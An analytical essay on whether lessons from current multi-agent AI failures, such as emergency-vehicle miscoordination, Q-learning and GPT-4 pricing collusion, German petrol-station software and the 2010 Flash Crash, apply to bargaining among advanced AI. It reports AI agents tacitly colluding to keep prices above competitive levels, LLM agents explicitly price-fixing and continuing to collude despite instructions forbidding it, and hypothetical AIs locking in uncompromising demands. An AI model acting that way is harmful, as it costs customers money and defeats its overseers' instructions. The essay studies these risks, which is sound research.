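# Do lessons from present multi-agent AI failures apply to bargaining among advanced AI systems?

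## What is said to carry over from today's systems to advanced AI?

A multi-agent failure is a bad outcome that comes from the interaction of several AI systems rather than from one alone. Researchers have found such failures in pricing software, in automated trading, and among language-model agents, which are programs that use a large language model to act on someone's behalf. Some AI safety research is about conflict among future systems far more capable than these, which might negotiate over resources for companies or states, or for ends of their own. People who work on that subject often cite the present failures as a reason to study it. How strong a reason these failures provide depends on how much of what is true of today's systems would still be true of the later ones.

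Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small experiment in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 to follow the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another to follow the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. GPT-4 Vision described road scenes to both copies, and each then chose an action. The copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each copy followed its own rule correctly, and both had the goal of letting the emergency vehicle through.

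In the imagined failure, two very capable AI systems have claims on the same resource. Each can build a successor and fix its conduct in advance, in a way the other side can check. Each builds one that will take 60 percent of the resource or fight. This would work against a flexible opponent, who would accept 40 percent rather than fight, but the two demands add up to 120 percent and neither successor can back down. Nobody has observed anything like this. The drivers failed because neither knew the other's rule, whereas the two bargainers may understand each other very well but want different things.

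### Bargaining, threats and dilemmas

Bargaining means choosing among outcomes that all parties prefer to conflict but rank differently. Jesse Clifton's research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), uses the example of two countries that dispute a territory worth *d* to each. One country would win a war with probability *p*, and each side would lose *c* by fighting. War is therefore worth *pd* − *c* to that country and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c* to its rival. These add up to *d* − 2*c*, so if the territory can be divided, there is always some division that both countries prefer to war, and the range of such divisions is 2*c* wide. If *d* is 100, *p* is one half and *c* is 15, each side expects 35 from fighting and does better with any larger share. Both countries would then prefer a 60–40 split to war, whichever of them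 gets the 60. Demanding 60 percent is therefore not a mistake in itself, since a flexible opponent should accept it.

An agent makes a credible commitment when it binds its future conduct in a way that others have good reason to believe. Credible commitment matters most for threats. A threat is a declared intention to harm another party unless it complies, where carrying out the threat would also harm the threatener. In Clifton's example, if the target gives in, it loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. Once the target has refused, the threatener would lose 2 and gain nothing by carrying out the threat, so a target that realizes this will refuse. But if the threatener has first made it impossible to back down, and the target knows this, the target has to choose between losing 5 and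 losing 10.

In a social dilemma, everyone does better if everyone cooperates, but each has a reason not to. Clifton gives a formal version for two players. Each gets *R* if both cooperate and *P* if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets *T* and the cooperator gets *S*. The game is a social dilemma if *R* > *P*, *R* > *S* and 2*R* > *T* + *S*, and if at least one of "greed" (*T* − *R*) and "fear" (*P* − *S*) is positive. Both are positive in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with *R* = −1, *P* = −2, *T* = 0 and *S* = −3. In the Stag Hunt, with *R* = 3, *P* = 1, *T* = 2 and *S* = 0, nobody gains by defecting against a cooperator, so the only reason to defect is the worry that the other player will. The distinction matters for more capable agents because being able to see for certain that a counterpart will cooperate removes fear as a reason to defect, but does not alone remove greed.

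According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), multi-agent failures include hazards that are entirely absent when each agent works alone, so safety tests on single agents cannot predict them. Hammond and colleagues similarly exclude any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with one AI system. They sort the remaining risks by the agents' goals. Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same goal, conflict is failure to cooperate among agents with different goals, and collusion is cooperation where the public would rather have competition. They use "conflict" broadly to include any outcome that could have been better for one party without being worse for another, so an overfished lake counts as well as a war.

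### The continuity assumption

The continuity assumption is that findings about present multi-agent systems hold, at least in part, for much more capable strategic AI. Clifton's agenda briefly and explicitly defends something close to it. The agenda is about "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and Clifton grants that such systems will probably have quite different architectures from existing ones. Clifton still gives two reasons to experiment on existing systems. Some aspects of present deep learning may persist, which would make today's experiments directly relevant. If they don't, the experiments may still lay the groundwork for studying cooperation failures in more advanced systems.

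These two arguments support different conclusions. The claim that present methods will persist is a prediction that could turn out false, though it has been moderately accurate so far. The experiments Clifton considered in 2020 were largely on deep reinforcement learners, neural networks that learn by trial and error, often in simple simulated games. Five years later, Hammond and colleagues ran their driving experiment on language models. These agents are still neural networks, but they acquire most of their habits from human text, which is full of people haggling, promising and threatening. Some of what researchers learned about agents that learned from scratch may not hold even for today's language models.

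The argument from groundwork is safer but supports fewer conclusions. For example, Clifton sketches a scheme in which two learning agents agree on a measure of their joint welfare, follow the policies that maximise it, and switch to a punishment policy if they detect a departure. The scheme does not depend on what the agents are made of, and it could be useful for systems nobody has yet designed. But a person who relies on groundwork alone cannot cite the failures of today's agents as evidence that later agents will fail, because that inference requires the failures themselves to carry over.

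The same agenda lists three abilities that may change and thereby alter the nature of multi-agent systems. The first is making credible commitments. An AI system might prove to its counterpart what its own program will do, whereas a company today signs a contract and relies on a court. The second is modifying oneself or building successors, which the 60 percent case depends on. The third is modeling other agents, in the extreme case by reading their code.

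None of the three is clearly good or bad for cooperation. Clifton notes that enforceable contracts seem to have made large gains from trade possible. But commitment is also a way to win the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it, they crash. Openness may help a country catch its rival building a doomsday device, but it also gives a driver more reason to throw out the wheel, because the other driver can see it. Clifton also allows that credibility could become harder for machines in some respects, since they lack the signals that evolution gave humans, such as visible anger.

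So one document argues that present experiments are relevant and also gives reasons why later systems may differ in kind. These positions are compatible only if each finding must be shown separately to carry over. Clifton is similarly cautious about human cases. Clifton proposes studying nuclear deterrence, ransomware, hostage-taking and extortion rackets, but concedes that it is unclear how much these studies would reveal about transformative systems. To Clifton, they seem most relevant where humans remain involved in the decisions.

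### What the Hammond report infers from its cases

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* is the most systematic attempt in this literature to connect present cases with advanced systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation published it in February 2025 with more than forty authors. Clifton is listed third, so the report is not entirely independent evidence for the continuity assumption. It classifies risks by the three kinds of failure above and by seven risk factors that can lead to them, including private information, selection pressures, and problems of commitment and trust. It aims to tie each risk, wherever possible, to a real event, earlier research or a new experiment, so it includes thirteen case studies. Among them are the German retail petrol market, the stock-market "Flash Crash" of 2010, experiments on common resources, and the two drivers.

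Each of these cases shows only that a mechanism has operated somewhere. The further claim, that the effects are most severe among autonomous and powerful agents, rests on argument, because no such agents were available to observe. The Cooperative AI Foundation concedes in *New Report*, its announcement of the work, that most of the dynamics in the taxonomy have not yet emerged.

Hammond and colleagues also do not assume that everything carries over. They expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about one another, though it may still do harm in the near term. Greater capability may make the outcomes of conflict and collusion worse, because in those cases the agents' own goals lead away from the outcome people want. This distinction is sensible, but it means that the driving experiment's memorable failure rate of 77.5 percent measures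 a kind of failure that they expect to fade.

### Four kinds of lesson

Much of the disagreement about whether lessons from present failures carry over to advanced AI comes from assuming that each failure has a single lesson. People can learn from a failure that something can happen, what causes it, how often it happens, or how to remedy it, and these lessons do not carry over equally well.

The driving experiment shows that two agents can each perform well and still fail together. One example is enough to establish this and to refute a developer who thinks it sufficient to test agents one at a time. The lesson applies widely because it is a modest claim, and it should not be overstated. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the evidence on whether AI could escape human control, uses deception to show the limits of current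 evidence. A text model deceives by misdescribing things in words, while a planning agent might instead withhold data or tamper with its surroundings. Evidence of verbal deception may not confirm that a planning agent would deceive at all in pursuit of a goal. The review therefore recommends treating present measurements as baselines.

Measured frequencies carry over least well. The 77.5 percent figure is specific to two fine-tuned copies of a model now several generations old, forty scenes, and training examples that GPT-4 wrote. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the general rule that a single study is informative about one specific configuration and not about the effects of AI in general. The rule is meant for trials in which people use AI tools, where the gap between study and application may be one model version or a different group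 of users. The gap between this study and bargaining among advanced AI systems is much larger.

Prediction also has a theoretical limit. According to *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), an agent's past behaviour only partly determines what it will do in a new environment, even if the agent is assumed to be competent and to act optimally. Agents with different internal models of the world can behave the same way in one environment and differently in another. An observer can usefully narrow the range of what an agent might do, but cannot derive the probability of a particular action.

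The effects of remedies are harder to predict than the frequency of failures, because a remedy that helps in one setting can do harm in another. Letting the two drivers communicate solves their problem. Hammond and colleagues point out that when agents share the same preferences, one can announce what it will do and the others can follow, since nobody has a reason to lie or deviate. Between the two bargainers, however, announcing that one's successor will take no less than 60 percent is itself the aggressive move. Each side gains by announcing first, so letting them communicate gives them a reason to race.

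The last lesson is about causes, and the other three depend on it. Little carries over unless the cause of a failure is still present in later systems. If it is, the failure remains possible, its frequency is at least worth asking about, and a remedy that acts on that cause might work.

### A test of transfer

Biologists face an older version of the same problem when they test substances on rats to learn about people. The philosopher Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries* (2008) is about this problem. Russo's review of it, *Comparative process tracing* (2009), gives Steel's definition of extrapolation as transferring causal generalisations from one context to another "when homogeneity cannot be presumed". The easy method, which Steel calls simple induction, is to presume homogeneity anyway and let a result carry over unless there is a known reason why it should not. In *Escaping the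 extrapolator's circle*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott objects that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify where people know least, because they know of no reasons against it. The continuity assumption has the same weakness if it is held as a default.

The obvious fix is to check that the model population and the target population work in the same way. Steel calls the problem with this the extrapolator's circle, because anyone who knew enough about the target to confirm the match would not need the model. Steel's solution, comparative process tracing, is to work out the causal chain in the model and then compare the two populations only at the stages where they are most likely to differ, preferably at a late stage that any effect has to pass through.

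His main example is aflatoxin, a mould poison that causes cancer in rats but, as far as the experiments showed, not in mice. As Trott retells the evidence, the first phase of metabolism is similar in rats, mice and humans, but in the second phase mice detoxify the poison very effectively, while rats and humans do not. Human cells in the laboratory also show the same kind of mutation as cells in living rats. Researchers could therefore conclude that the rat is the better guide to humans without giving anyone the poison. (Khosrowi, whose own objection comes below, mentions that some philosophers doubt whether even this case escapes the circle.) Rats and mice respond differently despite being close relatives, so the fact that two AI systems are both neural networks, or both language models, does not settle whether a finding about one applies to the other.

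Steel's notion of a disrupting factor is also useful for AI. Such a factor blocks the path from cause to effect in part of a population, as the second phase of metabolism does in mice. Clifton's three abilities may be disrupting factors. If distrust leads to defection, for example, an ability to inspect the other party may block the path. In *Extrapolation of causal effects* (2019), the philosopher Donal Khosrowi distinguishes three levels at which populations can differ: the amount of some relevant quantity, the strength or direction of its effect, and the causal structure itself. Later AI systems will presumably have more general capability, which is a difference in amount. Capability might help agents cooperate up to some point and help them exploit each other beyond it, which would be a difference in effect. Successors that cannot back down differ in causal structure, because they add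 a path from bargaining to conflict that today's systems mostly lack. Khosrowi's *What's successful extrapolation* separates extending a trend beyond the data from carrying a claim into a new domain. A graph of cooperation rates over successive model generations extends a trend, so it gives little information about a domain in which that new path exists.

Khosrowi also objects that Steel's aflatoxin case differs from most policy questions. Researchers had already observed people who were exposed to the poison and people with liver cancer, and wanted to know whether the exposure explained the cancer. Policy-makers usually want to predict the effect of something that has not yet happened in the target. For example, whether free bed nets prevent malaria depends on whether people hang them over beds or fish with them, and a place that has never received nets has no statistics on this. The objection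 is more serious for advanced AI than for the economic policies Khosrowi had in mind, because the target population itself does not exist yet.

He suggests examining separately whichever parts can be studied, for instance by testing the insecticide on mosquitoes from the target region, and asking local people what they would do with a net. Researchers can't interview AI systems that don't exist yet, but they can study some parts of the problem now. Bargaining theory describes how commitment changes incentives for any agents with given payoffs, and experimenters can give present agents a commitment device, or access to each other's code, and see what changes. The conclusions will be conditional: a given failure is to be expected if later agents face the same payoffs and have the same abilities.

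Such conclusions should be stated as what Nancy Cartwright (2011), another philosopher of science, calls capacity claims. A capacity claim holds that a cause reliably contributes to an outcome across a range of circumstances, as magnets attract metal in and out of the laboratory, while the actual numbers depend on what else is present. For a result to count as evidence somewhere new, Cartwright (2013) requires that the cause can play the same role in both places and that the supporting factors it needs are present in the new one. The original study alone does not establish either condition. In *Predicting 'It Will Work for Us'*, Cartwright (2011) argues that establishing a capacity takes a great deal of theory, observation and experiment, and that a prediction also needs local knowledge.

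Applied to AI, this gives a two-step test. The first step is to identify the cause of the failure. It may be a limit of the agent, such as poor prediction or ignorance of a convention. It may be the incentives, in which case a perfect reasoner would be tempted to act the same way. Or it may be the surrounding institution, including its rules, the presence or absence of courts, and the speed at which a market lets orders through. The second step is to ask whether each of the three abilities (committing credibly, modifying oneself or building successors, and modelling others) would remove that cause, keep it or make it worse. A finding transfers if it is still true of the later systems for the same reason. If a similar failure occurs for a different reason, the present case did not predict it.

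The first step is harder in practice. Russo observes that different mechanisms can produce the same statistical pattern, and this is common in multi-agent experiments. When two language models fail to agree on a price, the result is counted as a failed deal whether one of them made an arithmetic error or both were deliberately holding out. To tell these causes apart, an experimenter has to change one thing at a time, first giving the agents better information, then changing the payoffs, then the rules.

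The two drivers' failure does not carry over to advanced AI. They fail mainly because of their own limits, since neither knows the other's convention, and partly because they lack a common rule. Better modelling of others removes that ignorance. Being able to make commitments does no harm here and might help, because drivers who want the same thing can bind themselves to one rule.

The 60 percent demands come from the incentives, and all three abilities contribute to them. Being able to predict that the other side will yield gives an agent a reason to commit, a successor gives it a way to do so, and credibility makes the demand worth issuing. Institutions also matter. Clifton remarks that the law typically does not let people ask publicly to be locked up if they fail to carry out a threat, and it is unknown whether anything comparable would restrain AI systems. The driving experiment is relevant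 here only for its general lesson that agents that are competent separately can fail together. A more relevant present-day case would need agents whose interests diverge, and a failure that persists or gets worse as they become better at pursuing those interests.

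## What do price-setting algorithms show about agents that learn to collude?

Sellers in the same market all earn more if they all keep prices high, but each can win customers from the others by charging a little less. Pricing software sometimes arrives at supracompetitive prices, which are higher than competition among the same sellers would produce, even though nobody has told it to. These prices benefit the sellers at their customers' expense. Whether more capable systems will also keep prices high depends on why current software does. In some cases undercutting would be unprofitable, and in others it would be profitable but the software hasn't learned that.

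### How Q-learning works

The best-known experiments use Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which action is best in each situation, or state. The program keeps a table with a row for every state and a column for every action. The number in each cell, *Q*(*s*, *a*), estimates the total profit from taking action *a* in state *s* and choosing the best actions afterwards. The program gives later profits less weight by multiplying profit one period ahead by a discount factor *δ* between 0 and 1, profit two periods ahead by *δ*², and so on.

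In each period the program finds the row for its current state, picks an action, receives a profit *π* and arrives in a new state *s*′. It then corrects the one cell it has just used:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *α*) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × [*π* + *δ* × highest *Q* in row *s*′]

The learning rate *α* sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. Suppose the cell holds 400, the period's profit is 50, the highest cell in the next row holds 500, and *δ* is 0.9. The bracket is then 50 + 0.9 × 500 = 500. With *α* at 0.15, the cell moves 15% of the way from 400 to 500, to 415.

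A program that always picked the action with the highest-valued cell might never correct an error in another cell, so it also has to experiment. Usually it picks an action at random with some probability, which shrinks towards zero over time, and otherwise picks the highest-valued one.

Q-learning is slow because it updates only one cell of its table per period, and its estimates for rarely tried actions can stay wrong for a long time. It also does not model the rival, whose past prices can enter only as part of the state. When the rival is learning too, the same action can earn a high profit in one period and a low one in another, and no general theorem guarantees that two such programs will converge.

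### The pricing experiment

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two Q-learning programs set prices for two firms with equal costs and similar but not identical products. Customers can buy either product or neither, and a firm that cuts its price slightly gains some customers but not the whole market.

Two prices serve as benchmarks. At the competitive price, neither firm could raise its profit for that period by changing its price alone. The monopoly price is what a single owner of both firms would charge, and it gives a profit margin about twice as large. Each program chose among 15 prices, from a little below the competitive price to a little above the monopoly price. Its state was the pair of prices from the previous period. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 states and, with 15 actions in each, 3,375 cells. The programs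 were given past prices and their own profits, but no information about demand and no instruction to collude. They could communicate only through their prices.

For each setting the experimenters ran 1,000 sessions, and they treated a session as finished when neither program's preferred action in any state had changed for 100,000 periods. With middling settings this took 850,000 periods on average. Their measure of collusion is the profit gain, the share of the distance between competitive and monopoly profit that the firms manage to cover:

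Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Across a grid of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and amount of experimentation, Δ ranged from 70 to 90 percent. For example, if each firm would earn 20 under competition and 50 under monopoly, a Δ of 85 percent means that each earns 45.5.

High prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, so Calvano and colleagues also tested what kept prices high. Once a pair of programs had settled into stable pricing, they forced one to cut its price for a single period, to the most profitable level for that period, and then let it choose freely again. The rival cut its own price in response. The program that had been forced to cut also kept its price low in the next period, even though its rival's last price had been high, as if it had learned to expect the reaction. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within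 five to seven periods. When both firms had been charging 1.78, the rival responded with a price of about 1.54, or 13 percent lower, whatever the size of the original cut. The punishment made the cut unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases, and the program that cut first lost an average of 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profits. After a small forced cut, both programs charged even less in the following period, which makes sense as punishment but would be odd if they were merely drifting back to their earlier prices.

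The experimenters also removed the conditions that punishment depends on. When they lowered *δ* to 0.35, so that the programs gave little weight to future profits, the profit gain fell from over 80 percent to 16 percent. Even without collusion, a gain of up to about 12 percent could arise because the exact competitive price was not among the 15 available. Programs without memory, which cannot punish, also achieved only modest gains. Adding firms weakened collusion but did not end it. The gain was 64 percent with three firms and 56 percent with four.

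### When undercutting does not pay

The theory of repeated games explains why the discount factor matters so much. Suppose each of two sellers earns 50 a period if both keep prices high and 20 if they compete. A seller who undercuts while the other's price is still high earns 90 in that period, but any undercutting leads both to compete from then on. In the notation for social dilemmas, the "greed" is *T* − *R* = 90 − 50 = 40.

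A seller who keeps its price high forever earns 50 + 50*δ* + 50*δ*² and so on, which adds up to 50/(1 − *δ*). One who undercuts earns 90 once and 20 in every later period, or 90 + 20*δ*/(1 − *δ*). Keeping the price high is at least as good if

50/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 90 + 20*δ*/(1 − *δ*).

Multiplying through by 1 − *δ* gives 50 ≥ 90 − 70*δ*, so *δ* must be at least 40/70, or about 0.57. At *δ* = 0.9, loyalty is worth 500 and undercutting 270. At *δ* = 0.5, they are worth 100 and 110, so collusion breaks down. Calvano and colleagues put the corresponding threshold at about 0.4 for the market in the Q-learning experiment, although the profit gain began to fall while *δ* was still well above that level.

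How quickly the rival detects cheating also matters. If the rival needs two periods to react, the cheater earns 90 twice, and the condition becomes *δ*² ≥ 4/7, which requires a *δ* of about 0.76. Software that monitors prices continuously and reacts at once therefore makes collusion easier to sustain, even if it is no more capable than a human manager.

This condition depends only on payoffs, patience and the speed of reaction, so it would apply equally to two perfect reasoners. The punishment also requires no binding commitment. Once one seller returns to the competitive price, the other's best reply is to charge that price too, so each has good reason to expect the punishment. The threatener in Clifton's example, by contrast, would lose by carrying out its threat, so it has to bind itself first.

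But meeting the condition only makes lasting collusion possible. Competing in every period is also an equilibrium at any value of *δ*, since a seller gains nothing by raising its price alone. Theory does not determine which outcome a given pair of agents will reach, and making both agents more intelligent does not obviously favour collusion.

### High prices by mistake

Sellers sometimes charge high prices because they have not learned that lower prices would earn them more. Calvano and colleagues discuss an early example, a 2008 experiment by Waltman and Kaymak in which Q-learning firms chose quantities instead of prices. The firms held back output, which kept prices up. They held back even more when they were short-sighted and had no memory. Punishment cannot work under those conditions, so collusion in the economist's sense could not have produced that result.

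Later work has made this a general objection. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) summarises the dispute. Abada and Lambin, and separately den Boer and colleagues, showed that too little experimentation can lead to prices that look collusive. Banchio and Mantegazza traced similar outcomes to the structure of the learning rule. Asker and colleagues found that prices can end up competitive or not, depending on whether the algorithm learns from the profits its other options would have brought.

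Such a mistake can last, for example, when two programs without memory have both drifted to the high price. If each last tried the low price while the other was also charging it, its cell for the low price reflects a profit of 20. The low price would now earn 90, because the rival's price is high. But random experiments have nearly stopped, so neither program tries the low price or corrects its cell. The errors also reinforce each other, because each program's high price keeps the other's high price profitable. With synchronous updating, each program would instead calculate after every period what all 15 prices would have earned against the rival's actual price, and update every cell. It would soon learn that undercutting is more profitable.

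This kind of high price should disappear as learners improve. An agent that can estimate demand and reason about prices it hasn't tried will not forgo an extra 40 a period for long, and a firm has good reason to replace software that does.

It is harder to say how much of the evidence on Q-learning is of this kind. The punishments after forced price cuts, and the collapse of profits at low *δ*, are good evidence that the pairs Calvano and colleagues studied had learned something strategic. In the setting the researchers examined most closely, only about half of the sessions ended with both programs playing a best reply to each other, but the average loss from this was just 0.2 percent of the attainable payoff, far too small to explain a profit gain of 85 percent. Still, these tests don't show whether the same is true of other learning rules or of real markets, where few researchers can force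 a price cut and watch what happens.

### German petrol stations

The main field evidence comes from Germany, where AI pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017 and stations' prices are public. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, compared margins at stations that did and did not adopt the software. Adoption raised margins, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted.

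*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, an earlier summary by two members of the team (Clark and Ershov, 2023), reports that adoption raised margins by roughly 15 percent. In two- and three-station markets where every station adopted, margins rose by almost 40 percent relative to markets where none did. Ershov put the increase in such markets at 30 percent in the description of a webinar for MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. All these figures are percentages of the margin, the gap between price and cost, so the percentage rise in pump prices was much smaller.

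The comparison with monopoly stations is the most persuasive part of the study. Better software could raise margins by predicting demand more accurately or by charging more at busy hours, but a station without competitors would benefit from that too. Margins rose only where stations had competitors and all of them had the software, which suggests softer competition. Clark and Ershov also report that where all stations had adopted the software, a station became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. This resembles the punishment in the simulations, although a simple policy of matching lower prices would look much the same.

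The researchers could not observe which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how many times a day a station changed its prices, how quickly it reacted to competitors, and how its prices responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. A station counted as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two of these four measures fell within the same four weeks. About 20 percent of stations met this test, mostly around the middle of 2017, which fits when the software went on sale. Some of these stations may have changed their pricing for other reasons.

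Stations also don't adopt the software at random. A manager might install it because they already expect competition to weaken, in which case the station's margins would have risen anyway. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, assuming that headquarters encourage or subsidise new technology for reasons unrelated to any one local market. This method is sensible, but it would mislead if a brand introduced the software together with another change that raised margins, such as a new pricing policy.

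The study also cannot show what the software had learned, because the research team never saw the programs and did not know whether competing stations bought them from the same supplier. If they did, the supplier could coordinate prices by pooling its clients' data, without separate agents learning to collude. CCentral's *AI helping gas stations collude, raise California fuel prices, lawsuit says* (2026) describes a proposed class action that accuses station operators of doing something like this through a shared pricing system. The claim is unproven, and if it is true, the case is closer to a traditional cartel coordinated through a software firm than to agents learning to collude. So the German evidence supports the claim that pricing software can weaken competition outside the laboratory, but it provides little basis for judging whether the cause would persist in more capable agents.

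### Language models as price-setters

Q-learning programs need hundreds of thousands of periods of practice, so they are poorly suited to setting prices in a real shop. But language models start with a lot of knowledge about markets. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in essentially the same market for 300 periods. Each agent saw prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, and could write down plans and insights for its own later use. Each was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or retaliation, and the agents could not talk to each other.

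Prices quickly and consistently became supracompetitive, and the wording of the instructions affected how high they went. One version repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. Another pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Both led to supracompetitive prices, but prices were higher under the first, and profits were close to the monopoly level. The agents did not need the hint about lower prices, since those without it still answered correctly when asked about the effect of undercutting.

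To test whether fear of retaliation contributed to the high prices, Fish and colleagues restarted the runs at early periods and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence advising it to avoid a price war. Over 3,024 restarts, prices rose by about 5 percent of the monopoly markup. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount. An agent's written reasoning therefore had a modest effect on its prices, but only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars. In ordinary play, when the competitor's price was one unit lower, an agent's price in the next period was about 0.10 lower under the first instruction and about 0.02 lower under the second. This looks like mild punishment, but it is weaker evidence than the response to a forced price cut would be. In some runs the agents also charged more than a monopolist would, which is not optimal under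 any strategic theory.

In an August 2026 revision, Fish and colleagues report that their results still hold with GPT-5.2 at a high level of reasoning effort. This is some of the best evidence that the finding holds after a large gain in capability, since a failure caused by GPT-4's poor reasoning should have shrunk. It does not prove transfer, however, because the restarts with implanted sentences used the GPT-4 runs, and the newer model may keep its prices high for another reason.

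Lee's experiment shows that results depend heavily on the model. Four firms set prices over 200 periods using the cheapest models from four providers, with reasoning at or near the minimum. In markets where all four firms ran the same model, the profit gain was 79 percent with Claude, 72 percent with Gemini, 24 percent with DeepSeek, and zero with GPT. The GPT firms gained nothing because they priced badly, not because they competed. Their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, so the market would look highly collusive if judged by prices alone.

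Mixed markets were no less collusive on average than uniform ones, although the market with one firm per model was less collusive. Gemini opened with the highest price and held it, while the firms running Claude and DeepSeek charged a few cents less and took a larger share of the profit. If one seller cut its price to 1.50 while the other three stayed at the monopoly price, its profit would rise from 0.20 to 0.34. Under competition it would earn 0.08. By the condition above, permanent punishment would deter that cut if *δ* were at least 0.54. But once a market had settled, the Gemini firms responded to a new undercut only about one time in five, so their rivals risked little by undercutting them. A more capable agent in Gemini's position might well defend its market share.

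Language models have also colluded in other ways. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold more than one good divided the market between them. Lee describes a two-firm version in which each firm withdrew from the good that its rival could make more cheaply. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 test by the company Andon Labs, which had Claude Opus 4.6 and other models run simulated vending-machine businesses. These agents could communicate by means other than their prices, and they used those means to collude. This explicit price-fixing is a worrying sign of what frontier models will do for profit when they have the means, though it is not evidence of tacit learning. Lee reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) found that prohibiting collusion in the agents' instructions did not reduce it, but outside enforcement did.

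### From pricing to bargaining

By the transfer test, high prices that result from poor exploration or stale estimates should disappear as agents get better at modelling others, because they come from the agent's limits. So should the mistake made by the GPT firms that priced their customers away. Collusion that rests on the threshold condition comes from the incentives, and greater capability probably helps it, because a better agent detects cheating sooner and understands what will follow. Fish and colleagues cite a similar pattern in humans from a study by Han, Huffman and Liu, in which managers with high cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high, while those with lower skills overestimated the profit from undercutting.

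The abilities that may set advanced systems apart also appear to make collusion more likely. Calvano and colleagues mention a theoretical argument by Salcedo (2015) that optimised algorithms will inevitably collude if each can periodically read the others' code while that code stays fixed. This would draw on two of Clifton's three abilities, modelling others and commitment. Calvano and colleagues doubt that the assumption is realistic for today's pricing software, but it is much less far-fetched for advanced systems.

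Strategic collusion is a good candidate for transfer to advanced AI systems wherever sellers meet repeatedly and can see one another's prices. But it is an awkward precedent for advocates of research on AI conflict to cite, because colluding sellers cooperate, and their success is a failure only because it harms a third party. They also solve a kind of bargaining problem, since they must agree on how to divide the gains without discussing it. When Calvano and colleagues gave one firm much lower costs than the other, the profit gain fell only from 85 to 71 percent. The programs settled on terms that favoured the less efficient firm, which somewhat reduced their joint profit. If the finding carries over to bargaining at all, it is a reason to expect more agreements, some of them at the expense of outsiders.

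Even that inference is shaky. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 language models on 38 standard games and found that a model's rate of cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma did not predict how much it demanded in bargaining. Average demands ranged from 32 to 51 percent for both cooperative and uncooperative models. Keeping a price high is also cooperation in a social dilemma, so it may be a poor predictor of how hard the same agent would push for the larger share.

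The pricing experiments contain some evidence about breakdown. A price war is a small conflict that hurts both sides, and the Q-learning programs reliably ended theirs. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to how the programs learned. Random experiments kept disrupting cooperation, so programs that could not restore it would have stayed stuck at low prices. Two systems that negotiate once over something large get no such practice, and their conflict may not be reversible. When the experimenters paired trained programs with partners they had not trained with, the profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 percent. It recovered fairly quickly, but only because the new partners could keep playing. The experiments also left out lasting changes in a firm's costs that its rival cannot see. When such changes are possible, a seller that sees a price cut cannot tell whether its rival is cheating or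 its rival's costs have fallen, so it risks either punishing an innocent rival or leaving a cheat unpunished.

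## What do trading-bot failures show?

Automated trading offers examples of both breakdown and collusion. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered in little more than half an hour. In simulations, learning programs that traded on private information colluded.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the day in a joint report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. The report drew on early work by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues. Their later paper, *The Flash Crash* (2017), studies E-mini trades account by account on that day and the three before it.

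At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, in an already volatile market, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast traders, other intermediaries and longer-term investors bought at first. Arbitrageurs also bought contracts and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling to the stock market. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. The E-mini had lost more than 5 percent in under five minutes, and buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day.

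At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to where it had started. But many individual shares and funds kept falling after the pause. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those securities' 2:40 prices.

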